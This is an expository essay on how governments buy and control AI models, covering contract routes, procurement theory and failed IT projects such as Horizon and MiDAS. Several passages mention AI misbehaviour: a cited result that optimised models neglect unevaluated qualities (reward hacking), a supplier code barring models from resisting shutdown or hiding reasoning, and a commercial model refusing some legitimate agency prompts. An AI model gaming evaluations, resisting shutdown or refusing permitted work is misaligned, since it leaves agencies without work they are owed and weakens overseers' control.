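# Government Procurement as a Way to Specify and Verify the Behaviour of AI Models

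## How governments buy AI models and what control would mean

Government procurement is the buying of goods, services and building works by public bodies, under rules on competition, price and record-keeping that private buyers do not face. Governments have bought software this way for decades and now buy AI models this way too. These are usually large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write documents and carry out tasks. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers, and whoever holds the weights can run and modify the model. Few governments train such models themselves, and most rent or license them from companies. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, reported in September 2026 that its AI agreements had widened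 access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

A government that does not train its own AI models may still want a say in how the models it buys behave. For example, a benefits agency may plan to put an assistant on its website where people can enter their income, rent and household members and ask whether they qualify for help. The agency would want the assistant to state the eligibility rules correctly and to say when it is unsure. If the assistant gets this wrong, some families that qualify may never apply, and others may count on money they will not receive.

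The agency needs three powers to control the assistant. First, it must be able to specify the assistant's behaviour in writing, in enough detail that someone can judge an answer against the specification. "If the applicant has not given the size of the household, ask for it before stating an income limit" is specific enough, but "Be accurate" is too vague. Second, the agency must be able to verify the behaviour by gathering evidence that the model it received meets the specification. Third, it needs change control, which is the power to obtain, refuse, delay or test changes in the model's behaviour. The agency may want a correction that the supplier has not made, or the supplier may introduce a new version that the agency does not want. An agency can have one of these powers without the others. For example, it might test a model thoroughly and find a fault, but have no means of getting it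 repaired.

### The layers that set a model's behaviour

Several layers, controlled by different parties, together produce what the user sees on the screen. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three of these layers for Claude, Anthropic's model. The case concerned Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms.

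The first is training, in which the supplier sets the weights by running the model over large collections of text and then trains it further to follow human intentions more reliably, which developers call alignment. The second is run-time safeguards, which work while people use the model. In the ordinary commercial version of Claude, they can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security users, has only a limited monitor. It records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot interfere with the answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

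The court's third layer is the usage policy, the supplier's contractual rules on what customers may do with the model. The customer promises to follow these rules, but they do not change the model's outputs. The court called the policy that covered military work "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. Companies that host models add rules of their own. Microsoft's *Code of Conduct* for its AI services, which applies on top of the company's product terms, requires customers to put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs, so a benefits agency seeking guarantees from a supplier may take on duties itself.

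Configuration has to be added to these. Whoever builds an application on a model writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives along with each user's question, and decides which documents the model can consult. The agency, or a contractor it pays, would put the current eligibility rules in the prompt or the documents. OpenAI likewise says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that users of its products deal with a system that includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement as well as the model.

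The remedy for a fault depends on which layer it comes from. Suppose the assistant quotes last year's income limit. The old figure may be in the weights, or the agency's staff may have left an outdated leaflet among the documents. The agency can replace the leaflet the same afternoon. It cannot retrain the weights, so it must wait for the supplier or try to correct the error through the system prompt. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, needed its supplier's help to fix a problem of this kind. It was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. According to the court, Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

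### The routes by which a model reaches an agency

An agency can use a model through a public interface, with its staff or website sending text to the supplier's servers and receiving an answer. The supplier keeps the weights, runs the safeguards and decides when to change versions, so the agency controls little beyond its own configuration.

Agencies often buy AI models through a reseller, which passes on access, or an integrator, which builds the model into a larger product. GSA's *Buy SI* page, updated in November 2026, lists offers to federal agencies from five AI companies and directs agencies to a reseller for four of them ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the site's current word for AI). Google's Gemini for Government costs 47 cents per agency until February 2027, so an agency has no payment worth withholding if the model performs poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI now charge by use,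 at discounts of 40% and 50% respectively. GSA also runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can try models from several companies. When it opened, officials described GSA as a "curator of sorts" that would determine which models agencies could test, as GovCIO Media & Research reported in *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce*. For many agencies, the available way to specify a model's behaviour is to choose among finished models, which is a weak method.

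A third route puts the weights inside a government enclave, a closed computing environment that the state or its cloud contractor runs. Claude Gov reached the Pentagon this way, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has described the arrangement. Once deployed, the model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. Updating it means replacing the whole model, after the cloud providers and the Pentagon have tested the new one with prompts that imitate real work. The Pentagon can therefore refuse or delay a change for as long as its contract lets it keep the old model, but it still has to ask Anthropic for any change it wants.

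By comparison, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026 under which it says its models run only in the cloud. It also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, including classifiers, which are programs that sort prompts and answers into permitted and forbidden. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, examined the agreement in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). She could not tell whether the department can demand the removal of a classifier that blocks something lawful, because the relevant language is not public. The customer is the same in both cases, but the two routes give control of the run-time layer to different parties.

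Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. An agency can run the model on its own machines, freeze it, retrain it and choose its own safeguards. But the agency must do this work itself, and unless it pays for support, no supplier has a duty to fix faults. Finally, a state can train a model itself or commission one, as some public bodies have done. This gives it control of the training layer as well, but most agencies could not afford it.

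### The language of purchasing

A few terms of the trade recur in what follows:

- solicitation: the document in which an agency describes what it wants and invites offers;
- clause: a single term of a contract. Governments keep standard clauses that they insert into many contracts, and GSA has drafted one for AI;
- order: a purchase under a master agreement that another office negotiated earlier;
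- main contractor: the company that signs with the government, which US lawyers call the prime contractor;
- flowdown: a duty that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. If a reseller signs the benefits agency's contract, a requirement about uncertain answers binds the developer only if it flows down;
- acceptance: the buyer's formal confirmation that a delivery meets the contract;
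- termination: the ending of a contract before its term. The US government can usually end one "for convenience", with no fault on the contractor's side.

Acceptance suits a bridge or a fleet of vans better than it suits a model, because a model may change after the agency accepts it. A model behind a public interface may be different within months, and even one in an enclave will eventually be replaced. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that a single review before purchase is not enough for weapons, because updates and retraining keep changing the system.

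How much an agency can write into the contract depends on how it buys the AI. Tillipman's article for Washington Technology describes the US federal routes. The most common route treats AI as ordinary commercial software under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. Part 12 limits the government's power to impose requirements beyond what is customary in the market, so negotiations start from the supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy. Other agencies get AI as an extra feature of an office software licence they already hold, and would have to reopen the whole licence to change the terms for the AI. Agencies that order under GSA's master agreements inherit the terms GSA negotiated and can change little.

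Two other routes give agencies more room to negotiate. Part 15 of the same regulation lets an agency negotiate tailored terms, for example on transparency, but the process is slow and agencies tend to avoid it for AI. "Other transactions", which are agreements outside the regulation that the Pentagon uses for research and prototypes, can contain whatever terms the parties agree on. The benefits agency has a modest budget and a website to launch, so it would most likely use one of the routes that start from the supplier's terms.

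### Buying is different from regulating

A regulator can make rules for everyone in a market, whether or not they do business with the government, and punish those who break them. A buyer's terms bind only the other party to the contract. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) describes the present American approach to military AI as "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate because such agreements lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes. She also finds enforcement limited. In a dispute under an ordinary federal contract, the contractor must typically keep working and seek relief later, usually in money, while termination removes the technology altogether. She is writing mainly about suppliers who want to restrain the government, but these remedies would be blunt for the benefits agency too, since termination would remove the assistant's thousand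 correct answers along with the ten wrong ones.

Some publications defend procurement as a way to influence AI. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, so its contract requirements can become de facto rules beyond the military. The Lieber Institute adds that firms put research money into the qualities that win contracts. Terms can also spread through cooperative purchasing, in which one US state runs the competition and negotiates the contract, and other states and cities adopt it without holding their own competition. Poor terms can spread to many jurisdictions in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) treats contract language as a tool that needs no new legislation, but shows that states seldom use it. In thousands of AI contracts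 from California, Florida and Utah, 77% of provisions were standard boilerplate, 5.3% concerned transparency and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability.

### Specifications that suppliers have already written

Large developers publish accounts of how their models should behave, and train the models toward them before a customer such as the benefits agency receives them. The best known of these accounts is OpenAI's Model Spec, first issued in 2024. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, calls it "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The revision groups the guidance under five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, which OpenAI treats as the foundation, and it should keep harm low, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care.

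OpenAI's Model Spec has a "chain of command", which settles whose instruction wins when two conflict. As OpenAI explained in March 2026, every policy in the Spec has a level of authority. Hard rules, mostly prohibitions, are at the top, and no customer can override them. Below them are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. A hint from the user is enough to change the default tone, but the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity yield only to an explicit instruction. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new version, and instructions at the highest level can come only from the Spec itself. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications inside them, and users direct the work. A government agency that builds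 on the model counts as a developer. This restricts a benefits agency little, since no hard rule prevents the model from explaining a housing allowance, but it might restrict a police force or an army more.

The Spec covers only part of the second of the agency's two wishes. According to Newsroom America's summary, honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. The agency would still have to specify which missing facts should stop the assistant from giving an answer, what it should say then, and when it should send the person to a caseworker. The Spec is a general text with nothing specific on eligibility rules, so the agency must supply those through configuration.

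OpenAI presents the Spec as a target, usually set somewhere between the present and three months ahead, so it is not a warranty. The company says its models fall short partly because training lags behind revisions of the text, and because a model can learn the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. It publishes a set of test scenarios, Model Spec Evals, to track the gap. With the October revision, it repeated that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A contract that simply required compliance with the Spec would therefore require something OpenAI says it has not achieved.

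OpenAI also revises the Spec at its own discretion. The October version dropped most of the detailed style guidance. It also moved the principle on controlling side effects, the unintended consequences of a model's actions, from the top level of authority to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted this move, though he judged the new Spec similar to the old one overall and reported an AI model's view that the move changes little in practice. A contract that cites the Spec should therefore cite a dated version.

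Other suppliers' documents differ in kind. According to Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on rules of action. Microsoft published a draft code for its in-house models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is 37 pages long and is due to guide development from 2027. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. An agency comparing bids from all three companies would therefore have three documents that don't correspond to one another, and it could check a model's answers against a rule more easily than against a virtue.

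OpenAI likens its Spec to a written constitution, which cannot cover every case in advance and needs later rulings to fill it out. The benefits agency's specification will also be incomplete. Its drafters can cover the seasonal worker with three employers and the grandmother who takes in two children in the middle of the month, but in the first week someone will ask about a household they did not anticipate.

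## What contract theory predicts

Economists call a contract complete if it sets out what each party must do, and what each receives, in every situation that could arise. Almost no real contract is complete. The household that nobody anticipated is an example of a situation left out, and economists have studied for decades how buyers and sellers behave in such situations.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, list the reasons for these gaps, and most of them apply to the benefits agency's assistant. The drafters cannot think of every case. Writing down the cases they do think of takes time, and ten yes-or-no facts about a household produce 1,024 combinations, even without counting the different ways people will phrase their questions. Some requirements are unenforceable because no outsider could verify them. For example, the agency and its supplier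 might both see that an answer was confusing, but a court would struggle to measure that. The parties may also leave a matter open on purpose, expecting to settle it after the legislature sets next year's rules. And a supplier that knows its model handles irregular incomes badly has a reason not to suggest a clause about them, because raising the subject would reveal the weakness.

Even suppliers, which have far more resources than the agency, write specifications with gaps. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports a test of twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. The specifications contained contradictions and often lacked the detail needed to tell a better answer from a worse one. Where the models disagreed sharply, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as frequent. Government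 drafters have similar trouble. Lawfare points out that GSA's draft AI clause does not define a phrase that determines how far its data protections reach.

Someone has to decide what happens in cases a contract leaves out, and economists call the power to do so the residual control right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to data licences, which cannot list every future use, and discusses who should decide about the unforeseen ones. When an agency rents a model, the supplier holds this right over everything except the agency's own configuration.

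### Cost-cutting and quality

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used this idea to ask when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. In their model, one manager runs a facility such as a prison, either as a private contractor who owns it or as a public employee. The contract fixes a price for a basic service. The manager then chooses two kinds of effort:

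- cost-cutting effort, e, which saves c(e) but harms quality by b(e);
- improvement effort, i, which raises quality by an amount worth β(i), after any extra running costs.

Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. The government and the manager can both see the results, but neither can prove them to a court, so the contract cannot reward or forbid them. Any change in how the facility works needs its owner's approval. If the two sides have to bargain over a change, they split the gain equally.

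Under these assumptions, the best outcome for society and the choices of the two kinds of manager come from maximising different sums:

- society as a whole: c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i
- the private contractor: c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i
- the public employee: (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

The contractor keeps the whole saving because the price is fixed and it owns the facility. It does not count the harm b(e) because that falls on the government. It receives only half the value of improvements because the government must first agree to pay more for them.

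The public employee needs permission for both kinds of change, so the bargaining takes the harm into account. But the government could replace the employee and still keep part of the gains, because other people in the organisation have learned the idea. The two sides therefore bargain only over the share of the gains that would be lost with the employee, called λ, and the employee gets half of that share. An irreplaceable employee has a λ of 1, while an easily replaced one has a λ near 0 and little reason to innovate.

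Suppose c(e) = 8√e, b(e) = e, β(i) = 12√i and λ = ⅔. Each party increases effort until its marginal return equals its marginal cost, which is 1. The contractor therefore chooses e = 16, where 4/√e = 1, and the employee chooses e = 1, where ⅓(4/√e − 1) = 1. The socially optimal level is e = 4, where 4/√e − 1 = 1. The same method gives the improvement efforts, i.

| | e | Saving c(e) | Harm b(e) | i | Improvement β(i) | Net gain |
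|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 4 | 16 | 4 | 36 | 72 | 44 |
| Private contractor | 16 | 32 | 16 | 9 | 36 | 27 |
| Public employee | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 24 | 26 |

The contractor saves the most money, but the harm and the effort offset the entire saving. The employee does little harm but also saves little and makes few improvements. The contractor wins narrowly because of the improvements, and small changes reverse the result. If improvements are worth half as much, the employee wins by 11 to 6.75. An irreplaceable employee also wins, by 34 to 27. If cost-cutting does no harm, the contractor wins by 43 to 29. This agrees with the general results that Hart and colleagues prove. They show that contracting out is better when cost-cutting does little harm, while public provision is better when the harm nearly cancels the saving, as long as improvements matter little or public employees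 have strong incentives to make them.

The benefits agency's supplier might cut costs by sending some questions to a smaller model, or by limiting how long the model reasons before it answers. Ordinary applicants would notice nothing, but someone with three part-time jobs might get a worse answer. The supplier might improve the assistant by teaching it to ask better follow-up questions.

Hart and colleagues found a similar pattern in American prison contracts. The main accreditation body had 463 standards for adult prisons, covering details such as calories and the time between meals. Its standard on the use of force required little more than that guards use it as a last resort. A contractor running an immigration detention centre in New Jersey had won the contract partly by assuming lower wages. It hired guards who had previously guarded warehouse goods, as the contract allowed, but breached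 the contract by giving them too little training. The immigration service failed to enforce the contract even where the breach was plain. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries over fifteen months, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51, although the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. Hart and colleagues do not claim that these few cases are systematic evidence.

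Two other examples in the paper are closer to the problem of buying AI. Weapons suit private supply because the buyer can set precise performance requirements and innovation matters greatly. Foreign policy does not, because the government would have to renegotiate the contract whenever it changed its mind about a country. An AI assistant resembles both. The agency can require correct income limits for a fixed list of sample households, much as an army specifies the range of a missile, but it cannot set such a precise requirement for a conversation with a frightened tenant who has misunderstood the form.

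Public provision also gives the government less control over AI than over prisons. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) notes that companies which build their own software with AI still depend on outside AI suppliers, and can reduce this dependence partly by running open models on their own machines. If an agency's own staff built the assistant on a rented model, the supplier could still make cost cuts without the agency's approval. If the model runs in a government enclave, the agency can block such cuts but still has to bargain for improvements.

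### Bonuses for measured tasks

A bonus for accuracy, meant to fix these incentives, can backfire for reasons that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their best-known example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

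In the simplest version of the model, a worker has several unrelated tasks, and the best bonus rate for each is B′/(1 + rC″σ²). B′ is what a little more effort is worth to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk, C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome, and σ² is the measurement error. The bonus should therefore be smaller when the measure is noisier.

The result changes when a second, unmeasurable task competes for the same effort. The numerator becomes B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂), where B₁ and B₂ are the values of more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and C₁₂/C₂₂ shows how strongly the tasks compete. If both tasks draw equally on one pool of effort and are worth the same, the numerator is zero and so is the best bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is best even for a worker who does not mind risk. The proof relies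 on people being willing to do some work without a bonus, which may be less true of a company unless it cares about its reputation or its next contract.

If the agency pays its supplier extra for each percentage point on a test of 500 standard cases, the supplier will work on those cases and may neglect whether the assistant admits uncertainty about unusual ones. The agency could instead pay a flat fee and restrict what the supplier may do, for example by forbidding it to change the model without notice. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such restrictions as substitutes for bonuses when performance is hard to measure.

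The same logic applies inside the supplier's laboratory, where developers train a model against an evaluation. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that under a few general assumptions an optimised model puts too little effort into the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. They add that the problem grows with the number of tools a model can use, because many pairs of tools create a new way for the model to fail. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero as tools are added.

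This proof shows the direction of the distortion but not its size in any actual product. It also assumes that a model divides a fixed amount of effort among separate qualities. Training that makes a model more careful on tested questions may also make it more careful on untested ones, in which case rewarding the measured quality would improve the unmeasured one too. To find out whether a supplier's training carries over in this way, the agency would have to test the model on cases the supplier had not seen.

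### Bargaining once the agency depends on its supplier

Competition before the contract may not solve much of this. The economist Harold Demsetz proposed in 1968 that a government could control a natural monopoly, such as a local power network, by auctioning the right to run it. Crocker and Masten (1996) trace much of the modern theory of contracts to the replies to this idea. In one reply, *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, Williamson (1976) studied the bidding for cable television in Oakland, California, and found that franchise contracts had much worse problems than their supporters had recognised.

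The main problem arises after the auction. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson explains that a buyer and a seller often make investments that are useful only in their dealings with each other. An auction with many bidders then turns into a relationship with very few alternatives, both during the contract and at renewal, a change Williamson called the fundamental transformation. A UBS page on Williamson's work gives Oliver Hart's example of a coal mine that wants a power plant next door. Before anyone builds, the mine can choose among many power companies. Once a company has built there, it would have to ship in coal from elsewhere if it fell out with the mine, so the two must deal with each other.

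The agency would become dependent more gradually. Its staff would learn how one model tends to behave, adjust the system prompt to suit it, connect the assistant to the case records and train caseworkers to use its summaries. Moving to another supplier would mean redoing part of this work, so the agency's threat to leave would become less believable each month. If the legislature then changed the definition of a household, the supplier could charge more for the adjustment than it would have risked asking in its original bid, which economists call hold-up.

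A good first contract can limit hold-up, because its terms are the starting point for any later bargaining. A fixed price for a stated number of changes, agreed while there are still rival bidders, would protect the agency better than a promise to discuss changes in good faith. The agency can also invest in things that would be useful with any supplier. For example, it might keep its prompts plain and own its test cases. Williamson notes that a buyer can redesign what it buys to make it less specialised, though with some loss of performance. *Going Headless?* (2026) similarly argues that a specialist firm that depends on a large AI platform can gain notice, predictability and remedies from a contract, but should still keep control of its evidence, evaluation and review.

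Hold-up is not inevitable. London Underground tendered a thirty-year contract to run, maintain and renew its electricity network, and *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* found none of the trouble seen in Oakland. But it is easier to describe thirty years ahead what a power network must do than what an assistant must do, so the case is weak evidence about the agency's prospects of avoiding hold-up.

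### The supplier's own incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield extend this theory from people and firms to the relationship between a developer and its AI system. A developer cannot write down a reward for every possible action, just as a buyer cannot list every duty. The causes are much the same: limited foresight, the cost of design, and goals that nobody yet knows how to express in a form suitable for training. They conclude that errors in the reward are routine and largely unavoidable.

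Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock it over. A person working on the same terms will walk around the vase, even though the contract does not mention vases, because the person knows that courts, employers and neighbours would disapprove of breaking it. The person treats avoiding the vase as an unwritten part of the agreement, which lawyers call an implied term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a similar ability to work out what a community would consider wrong.

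The benefits agency therefore relies on two incomplete agreements: its contract with the supplier, and the specification and training through which the supplier shapes the model. Even a perfectly clear clause can fail if the supplier cannot reliably train the model to behave as the clause requires.

Language models have learned much about social norms from human writing, so they are better able than the robot to fill gaps. A current model would probably not invent an eligibility rule for the grandmother who takes in two children if its instructions told it to be careful. But models fill gaps differently from one another. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that specifications leave the people who rate answers and the training process to settle conflicts between principles, and that even models trained on the same specification can disagree. The agency cannot assume that two suppliers' models will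 fill in the same implied terms, or the ones its caseworkers would.

### How well the theory fits AI suppliers

In the model of Hart and colleagues, one contractor serves one government, whereas an AI company trains one model for millions of customers. If all these customers want fewer false statements, the supplier does the work once and can earn something from each of them, so the agency may get a large improvement that it never asked for. If only the agency wants an improvement, the supplier can earn from only that agency. If other customers would dislike the change, the supplier loses by making it. A single agency's clause is therefore unlikely to alter training, although it may affect the system prompt, the safeguards or when a new version arrives.

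Law and custom reinforce this, since most purchases start from the supplier's standard terms. According to Lawfare, the government can insist on broader rights in commercial software, but a supplier may then decline to sell. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) treats working with the Pentagon as a business decision that firms may make for or against, even though the department spends about half a trillion dollars a year on contracts. A benefits agency has much less to offer. It could improve its position by buying jointly with others or by asking for something private customers also want.

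Competition and reputation can protect the agency even without a contract clause. Hart and colleagues show that if customers can judge quality and choose among competing suppliers, private firms have exactly the right incentives, because each loses income when its quality falls. They think this could work for schools, which parents can judge, but much less well for hospitals, since patients often cannot tell when a hospital has withheld care to save money. The agency is somewhere between the two. It will quickly notice if the assistant becomes slow or rude, but wrong advice to rare types of household could go unnoticed for a year. The supplier's other customers would not notice either, since they do not ask about housing allowances.

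Public buyers may also rely less on reputation than private buyers do. In *relational* enforcement, a party keeps its word to preserve the relationship, without a court's involvement. In *Formal and Relational Contract Enforcement*, Petersen and Elston (2026) used a language model to classify enforcement clauses in government contracts. Their first analyses found that public contracts rely heavily on formal remedies such as termination and penalties. This is only indirect evidence, because a supplier can worry about its reputation whatever the contract says.

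The theory may be too optimistic in one respect. Hart and colleagues assume that the buyer can see the quality it gets but cannot prove it to a court. An agency buying AI may not see the quality at all. If the supplier quietly shortens the AI model's reasoning, the agency may not notice, and then it cannot bargain over the change.

### Predictions that evidence can test

The theory leads to six predictions about governments that buy AI models:

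1. Contracts will be precise about things that are easy to describe and check, such as price, data storage and hours of service, and vague about what the model should answer. Many contracts with requirements detailed enough to judge an answer would count against this.
2. When a supplier can cut costs without breaching the contract, quality will fall mostly where the contract does not measure it. The prediction fails if outsourced systems do as well on unmeasured qualities as on measured ones.
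3. Models will do better on the tests that decide a purchase than on similar cases the supplier has not seen. Equal results on both would refute it.
4. A change will cost more after the award than it would have cost in the original bid, and the difference will grow as the agency comes to depend on the supplier. Evidence that incumbents regularly lose when contracts come up for renewal would weaken this.
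5. Single agencies will obtain changes in configuration and safeguards much more often than changes in training. Large or joint buyers may do better, as may buyers whose wishes other customers share. If small agencies often get models retrained to their own specifications, the theory has misjudged the market.
6. With the same clauses, agencies that can test a model and have a usable alternative will get better behaviour than agencies that cannot. If skill and alternatives make no difference, then either the wording of the contract or the supplier's reputation must be doing more of the work than the theory suggests.

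## Case reports of government IT and bought algorithms

When a government software purchase goes badly, auditors, judges and public inquiries sometimes reconstruct it in detail, and their findings offer a first check on the theory's predictions. Six cases are especially useful:

- the National Programme for IT in the NHS, launched in 2002, which aimed to give every patient in England an electronic record;
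- Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu ran for the British Post Office;
- MiDAS, a system in Michigan that decided whether people claiming unemployment benefit had committed fraud;
- EVAAS, a statistical product that scored teachers in Houston;
- Aspire, the contract through which HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, bought most of its IT;
- Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, which a government department devised and ran itself.

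### Requirements that did not settle what the system should do

Horizon began as a plan to pay social security benefits by card. In May 1996 the Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters, which ran the post office network, hired Pathway, a subsidiary of the computer company ICL, to replace paper order books with a magnetic card and computerise about 19,000 post offices. According to *The Cancellation of the Benefits Payment Card project* (2000), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, the signed contract contained some 289 "agreements to agree", points whose details the parties promised to settle later. Some were trivial, such as the logos on the card, but others covered the security procedures, including how these would adapt when patterns of fraud changed. The parties had still not settled the security points when the government cancelled the card three years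 later.

The auditors thought that choosing a supplier before finishing the requirements was a major cause of the later trouble. It also weakened the purchasers' remedies. Pathway had expected to settle the open points within three months, and when it didn't, it obtained an amendment freeing it from liability for the resulting delays. In December 1997 it asked for either 30% more money, or 5% more and five extra years. This looks like hold-up, but Pathway had also misjudged the job. It had planned mainly to combine existing software, and found that it had to write much more new code.

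The purchasers had ranked Pathway last of three bidders on eight of eleven technical and management criteria. They chose it because its bid was narrowly the cheapest and it accepted more risk. It had added only £20 million to its price to cover liability for up to £200 million in damages, while its rivals had added the full amount. The purchasers never claimed those damages because they feared a legal battle would distract the company from finishing the work. The National Audit Office's *The cancellation of the Benefits Payment Card project* puts the lost opportunities to prevent benefit fraud at over £300 million. Post Office Counters recorded charges of £571 million in its accounts, and ICL recorded £180 million.

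The NHS programme had detailed requirements, but they suited many users badly. In 2003 and 2004 the Department of Health awarded five ten-year contracts, worth about £5 billion, to four suppliers. It wanted standard systems in all the trusts, which run NHS hospitals and other services, but the trusts needed more tailoring than it had expected. Margaret Hodge, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, said in the committee's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) that the one-size-fits-all system had "proven to be unworkable".

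The Department responded by letting hospitals choose the modules they wanted. The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) found that the Department could then no longer easily compare what hospitals had with what it had first specified. The Department reported that 91% of the functions of the hospital system for London and the South worked. But it counted a function as complete once it worked in a single place, such as one ward, and the auditors thought this risked overstating progress. They judged that the £2.7 billion spent on detailed care records by March 2011 was not value for money.

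Other parts of the same programme went well. Suppliers delivered a national broadband network and a system for storing X-rays, and the share of X-rays reported within 48 hours rose from 40% to 75%. This fits the prediction that contracts work better for things that are easy to describe, since a network connection is much easier to specify than a record that doctors, nurses and midwives will all use. But hospital staff also did not have to reorganise their work around the network, which may explain part of its success.

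### Systems that the buyer did not check

The government dropped the benefit card but still computerised the post offices. Horizon reached the branches in 2000, and Fujitsu, which later absorbed ICL, operated it. At the start of each trading period of four or five weeks, the cash and stock in a branch had to match Horizon's records. The system then recorded every transaction and calculated what the branch should hold when the period ended. If a fault recorded a customer's £200 bill payment twice, Horizon's total would be £200 more than was in the till. The Post Office expected the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch under contract, to make up the shortfall.

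The Post Office had few independent means of telling a software fault from a theft. Fraser (2019), the High Court judge in a group action by sub-postmasters, noted in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that the experts had no document showing what share of Fujitsu's tests the system had passed. Fujitsu charged for some requests for audit data, and the parties disputed whether this deterred the Post Office from making them. Sub-postmasters had to pay any shortfall in their accounts, but the Post Office kept no figures on how often they successfully challenged its corrections to those accounts. For one client, the bank Santander, 77% of disputed corrections were upheld. The Post Office's expert took this as a sign that the process worked well, but Fraser replied that about one in four of these corrections had therefore been wrong.

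An earlier judgment in the same litigation, which appears in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, describes a complaint by a sub-postmaster, Mrs Stubbs. The Post Office had promised her MP a full investigation, which, as far as the judge could tell, consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

The buyers' attitude dated from the original contract. The National Audit Office had found in 2000 that, because the supplier, Pathway, was to bear the risk of failure, the buyers felt less "need to know" how its system worked. The contract also did not oblige Pathway to hand over its lists of risks. But the Post Office did have some warning. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) notes that some of the Post Office's internal documents recorded shortcomings in Horizon, and that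 in court it had to argue that those documents were mistaken. The court found that the system had been "not remotely robust" between 2000 and 2010.

That ruling came almost twenty years after Horizon was introduced. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes harms ranging from having to repay small sums to going to prison for crimes people had not committed. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports around 1,000 wrongful convictions. By the time the Post Office published *We apologise unreservedly*, 9,100 people had received over £1.2 billion in redress.

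Michigan's MiDAS produced similar accusations, but the state had less excuse for missing the errors because its own staff could have reread the files. Bridge Michigan reports that the system was designed without human oversight. A call from an employee to the claimant or employer might have shown that an apparent fraud was an honest mistake, but the design did not require one. This was therefore a failure of specification as well as verification. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. In autumn 2015, the state unemployment agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings.

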